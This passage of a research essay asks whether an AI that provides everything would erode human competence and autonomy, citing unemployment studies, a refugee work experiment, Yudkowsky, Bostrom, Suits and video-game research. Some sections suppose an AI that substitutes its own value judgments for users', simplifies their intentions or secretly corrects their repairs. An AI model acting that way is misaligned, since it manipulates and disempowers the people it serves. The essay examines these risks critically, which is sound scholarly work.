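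Unemployment had similar effects outside Marienthal. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) mentions a 1938 review of more than 100 studies of unemployment, which generally concluded that people who lost their jobs also lost purpose, confidence and any structure to their time, and became apathetic rather than politically radical. Their apathy is closer to the shutting down that Reeve and colleagues found in students whose needs were merely unmet than to the defiance they linked to frustrated needs. But nobody measured needs in the 1930s, and poverty could have had the same effects.

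Jahoda later set out what a job gives people besides pay. It structures their day, keeps them active and brings them into contact with people they wouldn't otherwise meet. It also involves them in a shared effort where they can feel useful, and gives them a recognised place in society. She called these benefits latent, because people get them whether or not they took the job for that reason.

Jahoda's list only partly matches the three needs in self-determination theory. Social contact can provide relatedness, and feeling useful partly overlaps with competence, although a person can be useful for years at a task without getting better at it. The theory has no separate need for a structured day. Nothing on Jahoda's list corresponds to autonomy, which many jobs restrict. An AI that ended work might therefore increase people's autonomy while removing several benefits of work they hadn't noticed.

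The villagers of Marienthal lost most of their income along with their work, and the researchers had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how much of the apathy came from having nothing to do and how much from poverty. If an AI provided everything, people would lose their work but still be rich. To study the effects of that, researchers have to hold income constant.

### The same pay, with and without a job

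Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh. The refugees had fled Myanmar and had no legal right to work, and 78 per cent of the sample counted as depressed on a standard questionnaire. Blocks of the camps were randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first group got 50 taka a week (about 60 cents) for answering a short survey. The cash group got 450 taka a week for the same survey, and the work group earned about 450 taka a week by doing a job.

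The job was to walk around the block four times a day and mark a sheet of pictures to record what fifteen neighbours were doing. It took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, for eight weeks. The researchers had invented the job, but they told workers that aid organisations would use the information to plan services. Many workers made mistakes at first and few did after the third week, so the job took some learning, though it remains unclear whether invented work can be a real challenge.

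Compared with the group that got 50 taka, people with the job scored 0.21 units better on a standardised index of depression, stress, self-worth and similar measures. People with the cash scored only 0.06 better, which could be due to chance. The job reduced depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers had reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on tests of memory and arithmetic. Life satisfaction was the only measure that cash raised about as reliably as the job did, which fits the Swedish results.

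After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked for the lowest pay they would accept. Roughly two-thirds were willing to work for nothing. More than half chose the unpaid work over 200 taka for answering a brief survey, although that was about as much as the average refugee had in savings. This is stronger evidence than the answers to More in Common's survey, because people who said they would work for free then had to do it.

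Some of Jahoda's benefits don't seem to explain the result. Hussam and colleagues gave some workers a calendar of their working days, but the added structure made no difference. Workers had barely more conversations than the cash group, and those who had been most idle beforehand didn't gain the most. The clearest difference was in how much people thought they were worth to their families. Men rated themselves higher after working and lower after receiving cash, whereas women rated themselves higher in both cases. The researchers suggest that men, who traditionally earned the family's living, saw the cash as a handout.

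The families in the cash group received just as much money, so the men apparently cared about having earned it. But earning matters partly because a family needs the money. If an AI already supplied a household with everything, a father could still have a job, but it is hard to see how his wages could make him feel that his family depended on him.

The researchers couldn't test each explanation properly because they varied only the job and a few of its details. They also didn't measure autonomy or competence the way SDT researchers do, although the workers did feel more in control of their lives. The workers were no worse off six weeks after the job ended, and in some respects were still better off than people who had never had it. In Schulz's retirement home, by contrast, the residents who had gained from the students' visits declined after the visits stopped.

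### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

In October 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. The programme ran until March 2024. Some people took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they did carpentry, tailoring, gardening or renovation, or worked on projects they had proposed themselves. One man of 60, who had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, went to work on an archive of Marienthal's history. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down.

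Kasy and Lehner put the first 62 participants into similar pairs and chose at random which member of each pair would start work four months earlier. In early 2021, when only the first half had started, they asked both halves about Jahoda's benefits and about money. Those who had started scored 0.68 on a combined scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.57 for those still waiting. They also reported higher well-being, at 0.73 compared with 0.58. Starting work had no clear effect on anxiety or depression. A year later, participants were still doing better than long-term unemployed people in similar towns.

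These are large differences, but only about 20 people in each half answered the questions, and in the other towns fewer than a third of those invited did. The job also raised people's income, from about €890 a month to €1,280. Kasy and Lehner think the extra money is unlikely to explain the results, because cash alone has had small effects elsewhere. That is reasonable for well-being but less convincing for the combined scale, because one of its six parts measures financial strain, and that part improved the most. Recognition from others also improved clearly. The gains in time structure, shared purpose and social contact were smaller and may have been due to chance.

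The refugee experiment is therefore better evidence that work has value beyond pay. Marienthal gives some reason to think the benefit isn't limited to people in desperate conditions and can last more than a year.

### When a machine could do the job

Somebody has to think a created job is worth doing, and that may be harder when an AI could do it better. Gans (2026) presents an economic model of this problem in *Replaceable but Employed*, which assumes that workers care about producing something useful and about the difference their own work makes.

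Suppose a hospital interpreter helps a patient understand a diagnosis, and the result scores 10. If the patient would otherwise have relied on a cousin whose translation scored 6, the interpreter contributed 4. If an app would have scored 9, the patient still understands just as much, but the interpreter's contribution shrinks to 1. This happens even if nobody opens the app, as long as the interpreter knows about it.

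In Gans's model, losing meaning in a job can also lead to losing the job. An interpreter who finds her work less meaningful will want more pay, so an app that used to be the worse deal for the hospital may become the better one. If her contract fixes her wage, she bears the loss herself. A company that sells the app can profit from demonstrating it publicly, because the demonstration makes hiring an interpreter less attractive.

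This is a model and not a finding, so its force depends on whether people compare themselves with the machine. The evidence so far suggests that they do, but not very much. In the experiment with advertising slogans, people who thought an AI had written the slogans found the task only slightly less meaningful. SmarterArticles describes a study of twenty European countries in which a 389 per cent average increase in robot use coincided with a 3.5 per cent loss of meaningfulness. The robots had presumably changed people's tasks, so even this small loss may have had causes other than comparison.

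However, when a machine can do one task, a worker still has plenty of others. If an AI could do every task, she could no longer make the kind of difference Gans describes. For example, the Marienthal archive might not have been written without the man who compiled it, but with a capable AI in the village, he would have known that it would exist without him.

### Among people who still work

Nearly everyone in these studies lived in a society that expects adults to earn a living. This may make a life without work look worse than it would be under an AI provider. Someone who loses his job while his friends keep theirs may feel ashamed, and he would have less reason to if nobody had a job. But the studies may also make free money look better than it would be under an AI provider. The Swedish winners could keep working because employers still needed them.

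Unemployment was normal in the refugee camps and in Marienthal after the factory closed, but people in both places still wanted work. So being surrounded by other unemployed people apparently isn't enough to make people content without a job. They were poor, though, and had grown up expecting to work, so neither case is much evidence about people who are born rich into a world where their parents never had jobs.

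The studies also provide little evidence about what happens when someone else decides what is good for you. Lottery winners and people on a guaranteed income spent the money as they liked, which is probably why the Germans felt more autonomous. An AI that chose goods for people based on its own model of flourishing would leave them less to decide. The refugees had some experience of this, since they lived on standard rations of rice, lentils and oil, and regularly sold part of them at a discount to buy salt and vegetables. But all three groups in the experiment lived under the same restrictions, so comparing them can't show what the restrictions did.

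In Marienthal, the organisers deliberately let participants turn down a guaranteed job without penalty, although unemployed Austrians can normally lose their benefits if they refuse a suitable job. Some of the improvement in participants' well-being may have come from being free to refuse the work. The trial had no comparison group that had to accept the same jobs, so it can't show how much that freedom mattered.

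## The argument that provision defeats itself

The trials of cash and created jobs can show only how particular people reacted to particular kinds of help. A more ambitious argument is that an AI that provided everything would have to fail, whoever it provided for, because people need to be effective, and their efforts make no difference if the AI guarantees every result. Improving the AI's ability to provide would therefore make it worse at meeting the need for competence.

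### The argument in steps

For competence, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person can be competent at something only if the outcome depends on what she does.
2. A perfect provider secures every good outcome, whatever anyone does.
3. So under a perfect provider, no good outcome depends on what anyone does.
4. So nobody under a perfect provider can be competent at anything.

If competence is part of flourishing, as self-determination theory implies, the AI would also fail by its own standard, because it would leave out something people need.

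Contingency is psychologists' exact measure of how far an outcome depends on an action. *From helplessness to controllability* explains it through Steven Maier and Martin Seligman's work on animals that could not escape electric shocks. Maier and Seligman compared the chance of an outcome if the animal acts with the chance if it doesn't. If the two are equal for everything the animal could do, it has no control over the outcome. The usual measure of contingency is the difference between the two chances, according to *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*.

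Suppose the woman with the slipping gears has a 70 per cent chance of a working bicycle tomorrow if she attempts the repair. If she leaves it alone, the chance is 10 per cent, because the gears might settle down. The contingency is 0.7 − 0.1, or 0.6. Now suppose an AI checks the bicycle overnight and, if the gears still slip, fixes them with probability *h*. If *p* is her chance of success when she tries and *r* the chance when she doesn't, then:

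contingency = [*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*] − [*r* + (1 − *r*)*h*] = (1 − *h*)(*p* − *r*)

If the AI fixes half the remaining faults, her chances become 85 per cent and 55 per cent, and the contingency falls to 0.3. If it fixes all of them, the gears will work whether she tries or not, and the contingency is zero. Greater skill wouldn't help her, since any difference she makes is multiplied by zero.

A parallel argument for autonomy would be:

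1. A person is autonomous only if her life depends on what she herself endorses.
2. A perfect provider arranges her life by its own model of flourishing, whatever she endorses.
3. So under a perfect provider, she isn't autonomous.

This version is weaker, because SDT researchers wouldn't accept its first step. By their definition, the man with the exercise plan is autonomous if he endorses the plan, even if the AI would have got him to exercise anyway. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which sets out to measure how AI assistants disempower their users, gives the argument more support. It warns that an AI may disempower a user by substituting its value judgments for hers, even if its intentions are good. But it counts losing a skill as disempowering only if she needed the skill to see her situation accurately, or to judge and act by her own values. Forgetting how to fix a bicycle wouldn't usually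 qualify. An AI could therefore greatly reduce a user's competence without reducing this kind of autonomy.

The second step isn't inevitable either. *Positive Alignment* (2026) recommends AI that supports flourishing in a way that users determine themselves, so a provider could wait for the man to say what sort of life he wanted. But the AI may influence what he says. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to simplify them, because simple intentions are easier to satisfy. In the paper's simulations, an AI could drastically change people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations were very simple, so they show only that this could happen.

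### The $250 gift

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example in which it is hard to tell whether help has removed contingency. An AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest.

You were going to end up with $1,000,000 however hard you worked, even though you seem to have made 99.975 per cent of it yourself. If the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million.

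Now suppose a different AI gives you a flat $1,000,000 and leaves. You earn the same $999,750 and end up with $1,999,750. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much, but Yudkowsky suggests it has interfered with your life less, because each dollar you earned left you a dollar richer.

Your total is your earnings plus the gift. With a flat gift, earning one more dollar raises the total by a dollar. The AI that tops you up gives a dollar less for every extra dollar it expects you to earn, so the total stays the same.

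One could object that the total does depend on you, because the AI hands over the $250 first, and once the AI has gone, you would have only that $250 if you stopped working. Yudkowsky's reply draws on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone predicts your choice and uses the prediction to decide how much money to put in a box. He argues that because the AI chose the gift by predicting your behavior, you can't treat the gift as fixed when you ask what would have happened if you had been lazier.

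Oddly, this means that if the AI gave the flat million because it wanted you to have exactly $1,999,750, its gift would constrain you as much as the $250 did, although you would get the same money and do the same work. That makes it sound as if people should care about the AI's private reasoning. A commenter on the essay suggested more simply that people care what the AI would have done if they had done more or less work.

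The example undermines your competence less than your control. You did earn $999,750, and you can be very good at the job that paid it. If you had been idle, you would have been just as rich, but you would have led an idle life. The AI removed one of your reasons to work hard, but it didn't stop you from doing the work well.

### Two dangers of strong help

Yudkowsky warns about help so strong that people's choices no longer affect what happens to them, and about help that people trust so much that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. Either can happen without the other. If a robot secretly corrects every repair a woman makes, her efforts make no difference, but she keeps trying. If a man wrongly believes that the AI will rescue him from any debt, he may stop saving even though his savings still matter.

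Yudkowsky objects to having an AI deal with the loss of effort by hiding how reliable it is, because people may want to steer their lives and not just believe that they do. Mitelut and colleagues similarly distinguish being in control from feeling in control, and think people are poor at noticing when the two differ. They propose that an AI should assess its effect on people's future options separately from how much people approve of its help. In their formula, the penalty for losing an option can be too large for any gain elsewhere to offset.

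There is good evidence that effort falls when it makes no difference. According to *Effect of non-instructed instrumental contingency of monetary reward and positive affect*, many studies have found that an action becomes less frequent when the reward arrives independently of it. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes how researchers arrange this for rats. Each second, a rat has a 1-in-20 chance of getting a pellet, whether or not it presses a lever. But a rat that stops pressing may be sensibly saving its energy, so this doesn't show that free pellets are bad for it.

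Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and early socioemotional development*, came closer to testing for harm. They raised one group of infant rhesus monkeys with devices the monkeys could operate to get food, water and treats. A second group had devices that did nothing, and got the same things whenever the first group earned them. The monkeys with control were less afraid of a mechanical toy robot and explored more.

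That is quite troubling, because the monkeys with control and those without it received the same goods. But Mineka and colleagues had only 20 monkeys, in five groups of four, and just two groups had control. One or two bold monkeys could have encouraged their companions. The monkeys without control also got their treats when others chose to earn them, whereas an attentive AI would bring a treat when its recipient wanted one.

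The better-known research on helplessness is less relevant. *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* reports that people who learn that outcomes don't depend on their actions may come to feel that their efforts are irrelevant. But the original experiments gave animals shocks they couldn't avoid, and learning that you can't stop pain is very different from learning that you'll be fed whatever you do.

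### States that come only as by-products

Aiming at people's competence at all may also be a problem. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *States that are essentially by-products*, argues that some states come about only through actions people take for other reasons, so trying to produce them prevents them. One of his examples is spontaneity. A guest who tries hard to be spontaneous at a party is not being spontaneous.

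In *Sour Grapes*, Elster describes two mistakes people make about such states. They try to bring one about because it would be good to have, or they see someone in one and assume that somebody set out to produce it. If competence were such a state, an AI that tried to supply it would be making the first mistake.

Competence fits this description only partly. Deci and Ryan's pianist enjoys his playing while thinking about the music, not about how capable he is. But a man could also take up the piano purely to feel competent, and after a year of practice he might well feel that way. His motive wouldn't prevent this, though he would have to learn to play.

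A provider also has an advantage over someone working on himself, because its aim can differ from the person's. A teacher can set a problem to build a pupil's confidence while the pupil thinks only about the problem. Elster argues that commands and behaviour designed to impress defeat themselves as ways of producing these states in other people. Telling the guest to be spontaneous only gives him an order to follow. Setting a pupil a problem avoids this difficulty, because she can obey the teacher and still solve it herself.

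The provider's aim might still do harm if everyone knew about it. Desmond (2025), in *Against the Right to Work, for the Right to Contribute*, argues that this could happen if a government guaranteed everyone a job for the sake of their self-esteem. Self-esteem depends largely on the esteem of others, who may see a guaranteed job as a handout. He compares this to romantic love, which is worth much less to someone whose partner expresses it out of duty.

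Desmond calls this claim somewhat conjectural. Because few job guarantees exist, he relies on research about preferential hiring, which can lead colleagues to presume that the people hired are incompetent. He also reports two replies by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, that a guaranteed job is surely better for self-esteem than no job, and that people's opinion of a worker probably depends more on how she does the job than on how she got it. Arneson (1990) had also defended guaranteed jobs against the objection that people can't respect themselves unless they earn their keep in the market.

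The small Marienthal trial gives Kavka some support, because participants knew the programme existed to give them work and still felt more recognised by others after they started.

### What a good teacher supplies

The argument in steps has a more basic flaw. Whether an outcome depends on what someone does can depend on how we describe the outcome. The goats that worked for pasta they could have had for free are an example. They could have had pasta without working, but getting it from behind the closed door took work.

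An AI can secure working gears whatever the woman does, but if she does nothing, it can't secure the outcome that she fixed them herself. If her own achievements count among the good outcomes, no provider can secure every good outcome, and step 2 is false. If they don't count, step 4 doesn't follow, because she could still be competent at what she achieves herself.

So people can still gain competence under perfect provision, but competence becomes the only reason for the achievement, since the gears would have worked anyway. The origami frogs suggest that people can value what they make even when nobody needs it, while the refugees who rated themselves higher after earning money suggest that being needed matters too. We can't work out by logic alone how much competence people would get from achievements with no other purpose.

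The formula also shows that some help increases contingency. Suppose the AI, instead of fixing the gears overnight, tells the woman that a slack cable is the likely cause. Her chance of success if she tries rises from 70 to 90 per cent, while her chance if she does nothing stays at 10, so the contingency rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Good teachers help in this way, by making effort more likely to succeed without making it unnecessary. They have to accept that some pupils will fail, and an AI that helped in this way would have to accept failures too.

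Several researchers have tried to build this idea into machines. *AvE* (2020) describes a robot that helps by increasing a person's "empowerment" instead of guessing her goal and completing it. For instance, the robot might open more doors and let her choose where to go. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) defines empowerment as the maximum mutual information between a person's action and her future states, or roughly how much her choice of action controls where she ends up. It also shows that an assistant can reduce bystanders' empowerment while helping its user.

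The robot in *AvE* couldn't outperform one that already knew the person's goal. A superintelligence would often know what people wanted, and if it cared only about them getting it, it would have little reason to stop at giving them more options.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an AI whose objective depends on what people are able to achieve instead of what they end up with. For every goal a person might have, the AI estimates the chance *C* that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. In their preferred version, her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of all the values of *C*². Ignoring delay, someone who can reliably get whichever of eight outcomes she chooses has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power, while someone who gets the best of the eight whatever she does has log₂ 1, or 0 bits. By this measure, providing a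 single outcome perfectly is close to the worst thing the AI could do.

But the measure includes goals that a person can reach only with the AI's help. If a robot always fixes the bicycle when the woman asks, working gears count as something she can achieve. Whether the gears work also depends on her more than before, because the chance is 100 per cent if she asks and 10 per cent if she doesn't, a contingency of 0.9. She has a great deal of control without knowing how gears work. Contingency may be necessary for competence, but it isn't enough, because competence also requires something to master.

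Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to teach people useful skills, though they haven't proved that it would. They accept that making people less dependent on it would need something extra, such as having the AI plan as if there were always a small chance that it would start acting at random or working to reduce people's power. It would then have a reason to make sure the woman could fix the bicycle without it.

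### A guaranteed minimum

An AI that guaranteed only a minimum would leave everything above it to people, but whether this avoids the problem depends largely on how the AI provides the minimum. Suppose nobody may have less than $30,000 a year. If the AI tops up lower incomes to that amount, a woman who could earn $20,000 will have $30,000 whether she works or not, while a man who could earn $50,000 still gains $20,000 by working. Topping up therefore means that income no longer depends on work for the people who can earn least, and they may also have the fewest other ways to feel capable.

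If the AI gives everyone $30,000 and lets them keep what they earn, the woman will have $50,000 if she works and $30,000 if she doesn't. The German and American trials of a guaranteed income paid people this way, which may be partly why most recipients kept working.

A flat payment can also be too large. Yudkowsky observes that some parents help their children so much that the children never become strong, and gives the example of a $100 million trust fund. Such a child still has things to do, and each dollar she earned would still add a dollar to the total, but she wouldn't have much reason to care about it. The formula for contingency leaves this out, because it measures whether an outcome depends on someone and not whether the outcome matters to her.

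Some goods have no level above the minimum. If an AI cures every infection and puts out every fire, doctors and firefighters have nothing to add, and hardly anyone would want patients to die so that doctors could feel effective. A minimum that covered everything serious would leave people only less serious things to be competent at. The same problem limits Desmond's alternative to guaranteed jobs, a right to contribute to other people's interests with or without pay, because people can exercise that right only if others still lack something.

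A guaranteed minimum doesn't protect autonomy by itself, since an AI could guarantee everyone's income and still make all their decisions. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) reports that people who leave work voluntarily may have much better well-being than people who have to leave, even in the same material circumstances. It concludes that meeting material needs without giving people a say is probably not enough. People who choose to leave may have been happier or healthier to begin with, but the German trial of a guaranteed income also seems to support this conclusion.

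A government usually stops at a minimum because it can't afford more. An AI that could produce almost anything wouldn't have that limit, so if it stopped at a minimum, it would be holding back things it could easily give because it had decided people were better off getting them for themselves. The same would be true if it gave people only a better world with stable rules, which is Yudkowsky's own tentative suggestion. The remaining difficulties would be real, but people would know the AI could remove them and had chosen not to.

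## Whether designed challenges can satisfy the needs

Golfers choose a difficulty they could easily avoid. They want the ball in the hole, but they hit it with a club instead of carrying it there. If difficulties like this can satisfy people's needs for autonomy and competence, an AI could provide everything without holding anything back. It would only have to let people play, and perhaps design good games for them.

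### Games in utopia

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that games would be the only thing left worth doing. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas, 2006), the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains that this definition has three parts. The player has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal. And the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather use the machine.

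By this definition, many ordinary activities would become games if an AI could do them for us. A woman who chose to fix her bicycle herself, even though a robot could always do it, would be playing a game. Suits imagines a utopia where people can order a house by telepathy, and one resident builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill. He argues that people there would have nothing to strive for except in games, so playing games must be the supreme good.

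An online review, *The Grasshopper* (2018), argues that someone learning an instrument isn't just choosing an inefficient way to get music a machine could produce, because playing music is a different experience from hearing it. Hurka doesn't accept that games are the supreme good. He defends the weaker claim that good games are worth playing because they are difficult, and because someone who plays for the love of the game is enjoying the difficulty that makes it good. Rock, paper, scissors is a game, but not a very good one, because it is hardly a challenge.

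Suits's definition of playing a game fits self-determination theory (SDT) well. A player accepts the rules willingly, which is close to what SDT means by autonomy, and she has obstacles to overcome, which competence requires. But trying is enough to count as playing, and someone who tried and failed at golf all her life would probably not feel competent.

### When even self-improvement is redundant

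In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a "post-instrumental" world, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton's (2024) review explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Redundancy is shallow if machines do all the jobs but people still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn. Bostrom thinks that a culture with more respect for hobbies, conversation and the arts could cope with this. Redundancy is deep if people don't even need to do things for their own improvement. For example, tiny robots could condition a woman's body while she slept, and an AI could edit her brain so that she woke up speaking Portuguese.

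The unemployed villagers of Marienthal and the people on a guaranteed income faced at most shallow redundancy. A man who loses his job can still take up running to get fit, which nobody else can do for him. If redundancy were deep, he could get fit without running, so he would run only if he wanted the running itself.

Bostrom's answer is "artificial purpose". In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he explains that people could adopt arbitrary goals, as golfers do, and include limits on the permitted means in those goals. A woman who just wants to be at the top of Mount Everest has no reason to climb, because the AI can put her there, but if she wants to get there on foot, a lift from the AI would not achieve her goal. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson reports that artificial purpose is one of five "rings of defence" Bostrom proposes against futility. According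 to Hammerton, Bostrom also thinks an AI could design tasks and challenges for people.

In a review of *Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He argues that weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody knows exactly how much anyone could lift. If scientists fully understood genes and training, a computer could tell each lifter how much she would lift in two years, and a single training session missed for a funeral might decide the gold medal. If people had robot bodies, the person with the best body would win. Alexander expects that athletes would then compete mainly by arguing about what counts as an unfair advantage.

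This is a serious problem for contests but a smaller one for competence. A lifter who knows that two years of training will let her lift 100 kilograms still has to train. Brain editing would do more damage, because it would let people get the skill itself without training, not just the result. The rules of a game would have to forbid that too, and the ban would be hard to enforce because the editing could happen while a player slept.

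### How to engineer a challenge

An engineered challenge is a difficulty that someone creates or preserves so that others can overcome it. A designer can give everyone the same challenge, like a newspaper crossword, or fit it to each player. To fit it, a program estimates the player's skill from her past results, picks a difficulty, shows her how she did, and revises the estimate before choosing the next task.

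The formula behind chess ratings provides a simple way to do this. If *s* is the player's skill and *d* is the difficulty of a puzzle on the same scale, then:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *s*)/400))

A player has a 50 per cent chance of solving a puzzle whose rating equals her skill. If her skill is 1,200 and the program is set so that she should solve 70 per cent of her puzzles, the formula puts the target rating 147 points below her skill, and the program gives her a puzzle rated 1,053. It then adds 20 × (1 − 0.7), or 6 points, to its estimate of her skill if she solved the puzzle, and subtracts 20 × 0.7, or 14 points, if she didn't. The next puzzle is rated 147 points below the new estimate.

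If a player solves seven puzzles out of ten, she gains 42 points and loses 42, so the difficulty ends up where it started. If she solves nine out of ten, she gains 54 and loses 14, and the puzzles get 40 points harder. The choice of 70 per cent is arbitrary. Some people would find that success rate dull and others discouraging, so a good program would have to learn which rate suited each player.

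Suppose she practises for a year and her skill rises to 1,400. She would now solve 88 per cent of the puzzles she started with, up from 70 per cent. But the program has raised the difficulty to match her skill and gives her puzzles rated 1,253, so she still solves 70 per cent. She has to try in order to solve any of them, but her success rate no longer depends on whether she improves.

How much this matters probably depends on whether she can see that she has improved. A year ago she would have solved only 42 per cent of the puzzles she gets now. If the program shows her the puzzles' ratings or lets her go back to old puzzles, she can tell that she has got better. If it hides the adjustment, she lacks the fixed standard that a hill gives a hillwalker, and she may think she wasted the year.

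The program could also adjust the difficulty during an attempt. Some racing games slow down the computer's cars when the player falls behind. If a game did this enough, a player would win 70 per cent of her races however badly she drove, so even her effort would make no difference. Her position would be much like that of the woman whose robot secretly corrects her repairs at night.

Adjustment can also reward people for losing. If the puzzle-solver failed ten times on purpose, the program would lower its estimate of her skill by 140 points, and she would then solve about 84 per cent of her puzzles until the estimate recovered. She would have no reason to do this if she cared about getting better, but she might if she cared about winning.

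### What people get from video games

In 2006 Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski applied self-determination theory (SDT) to video games in four studies. In the first three, people played one, two or four games. Those who felt more autonomous and competent while playing enjoyed the games more, and their well-being improved during play. Players also felt more competent when the controls were intuitive. The fourth study surveyed people who played online games with others. Its main result, according to *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions in the Relationship Between Motivations, Problem Gaming*, was that autonomy, competence and relatedness each independently predicted enjoyment and future play.

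People can apparently partly satisfy all three needs through challenges invented to entertain them. But the evidence has an obvious weakness, because the same people rated both the game and their feelings, and someone having fun may rate everything highly.

Later research has looked for effects that last beyond the session. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* combined game publishers' records for nearly 39,000 players with surveys over six weeks. Playing more had little or no effect on how people felt, but intrinsic motivation had a positive effect, on average, on mood and life satisfaction. If that is right, an AI couldn't improve people's lives just by getting them to play more, because they would also have to find the game worth playing.

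Playing to get good at something may also help. Wierzbicki and Rodzeń (2026), in *Achievement Motivation, Meaning in Life, and Well-Being Among Video Game Players*, surveyed 296 university students. Students who aimed at mastery reported more meaning in life, which was linked to greater well-being. The researchers found no reliable link of this kind for students who aimed to outperform others. But the two estimates were close, at 0.07 and 0.04, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a single survey can't show whether aiming at mastery gives people meaning or having meaning leads them to aim at mastery.

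The research on problem gaming is less encouraging. *The Role of Videogame Micro-Transactions* also reports evidence that people whose needs are frustrated in daily life are more prone to unhealthy play, and that players with symptoms of gaming disorder tend to have less need satisfaction over time. Games may therefore work better as an addition to a life that already meets people's needs than as a replacement for one. That would be a problem for Suits's utopia, where games are supposed to meet nearly all of those needs. However, these players' needs were frustrated, and it is unclear whether people whose needs are merely unfulfilled would develop the same problems.

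### Sudoku instead of work

In five studies with 2,569 participants in total, Campbell and colleagues asked whether hard hobbies could replace some of the meaning people get from work. In the first, 1,145 people rated effortful activities as more meaningful but less enjoyable than easy ones.

Three experiments then tested whether effort made leisure feel more meaningful. Two of them, with 375 and 389 people, compared Sudoku with watching videos, and the third, with 400 people, compared it with an undemanding game of clicking to reveal things. In all three, people found Sudoku more meaningful, although the benefit levelled off at higher effort. In the last study, 260 people reported on their activities during their daily lives. More effortful leisure felt more meaningful and was still enjoyable, whereas other activities tended to become less enjoyable as they took more effort.

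This is encouraging for designed challenges, because Sudoku is a pure example of one. Someone removes most of the numbers from a finished grid for someone else to fill in. One of the four researchers works at Amuse Labs, a company that makes puzzles, but that doesn't explain the results.

The experiments compare Sudoku with easier kinds of leisure, so they can't show that Sudoku is as meaningful as work that somebody needs. Besides taking more effort than a video, Sudoku has a goal and a moment of success, and the comparison with the clicking game only partly accounts for these differences. People can also find a puzzle more meaningful than a video without finding it very meaningful.

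It is also uncertain whether people enjoy the effort. Radboud University's *Thinking hard 'hurts'* quotes the psychologist Erik Bijleveld, who says people do Sudoku mainly for the reward, much as he and his colleagues explained chess. His view fits Campbell and colleagues' first study better than their last, since the first associated effort with less enjoyment.

For a hard hobby to meet these needs, people also have to choose it. In *Leisure and meaning in life*, Iso-Ahola and Baumeister (2023) argue that leisure is defined mostly by the feeling of freedom and choice, and that it can help meet people's need for purpose and a sense of being effective. They also note that watching television is the most common leisure activity in modern society.

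### Chess and Go after the machines

People still play chess decades after machines became better at it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today no human would have a realistic chance in a match against a good program on a phone. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022. Many of those accounts are probably inactive, and much of the site's growth followed the pandemic and a popular television series.

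Game-playing programs also made people better players. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, four games to one. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before. Some of this was probably copying, but the players still had to choose their moves at the board without help.

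Lee himself retired in 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. His reaction may be more typical of champions than of other people. Lee had spent his life trying to be the best there was, and a machine made that impossible. An average club player has always known that thousands of people could beat her, so she loses little when a machine can too.

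Chess sites adjust difficulty much as the puzzle program does, by matching players with opponents of similar strength. Someone who improves soon meets stronger opponents and still wins about half her games. Many people play for years even though practice does little for their success rate in the long run. They can see their rating, and they know the other person is really trying to win. Perhaps a constant success rate does little harm if players have another way to see that they are improving.

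Chess is a favourable case, however, because people had no practical reason to play it even before Deep Blue won. Translators and doctors would lose much of the practical reason for their work if a machine surpassed them, and the popularity of chess doesn't show that they would carry on translating or diagnosing for fun.

### What a challenge seems to require

The evidence suggests that a designed challenge can satisfy the needs for autonomy and competence if people enter it freely, can really fail, understand the rules, build a skill that lasts, and do at least some of it with others. Some of these conditions have stronger support than others.

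Free entry has the most support, because many experiments have found benefits from choice. *Video games and disability* points out that people nearly always play video games voluntarily, so their need for autonomy is easy to meet. Players can also remain autonomous while following strict rules. According to *Development of basic-needs experience and finance-related attitude through game-based learning*, students may obey the rules of an educational game because they have decided to take part. Play could become less voluntary if an AI noticed that someone did not feel competent and prescribed her puzzles. She would also have to be free to stop without the AI nagging or shaming her.

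The argument that a designed challenge needs a real chance of failure rests mostly on logic, since a player who can't lose learns nothing about her ability by winning. None of these studies of games and hobbies was designed to compare people who could fail with people who only thought they could. Whether failure must also have consequences outside the game is a separate question.

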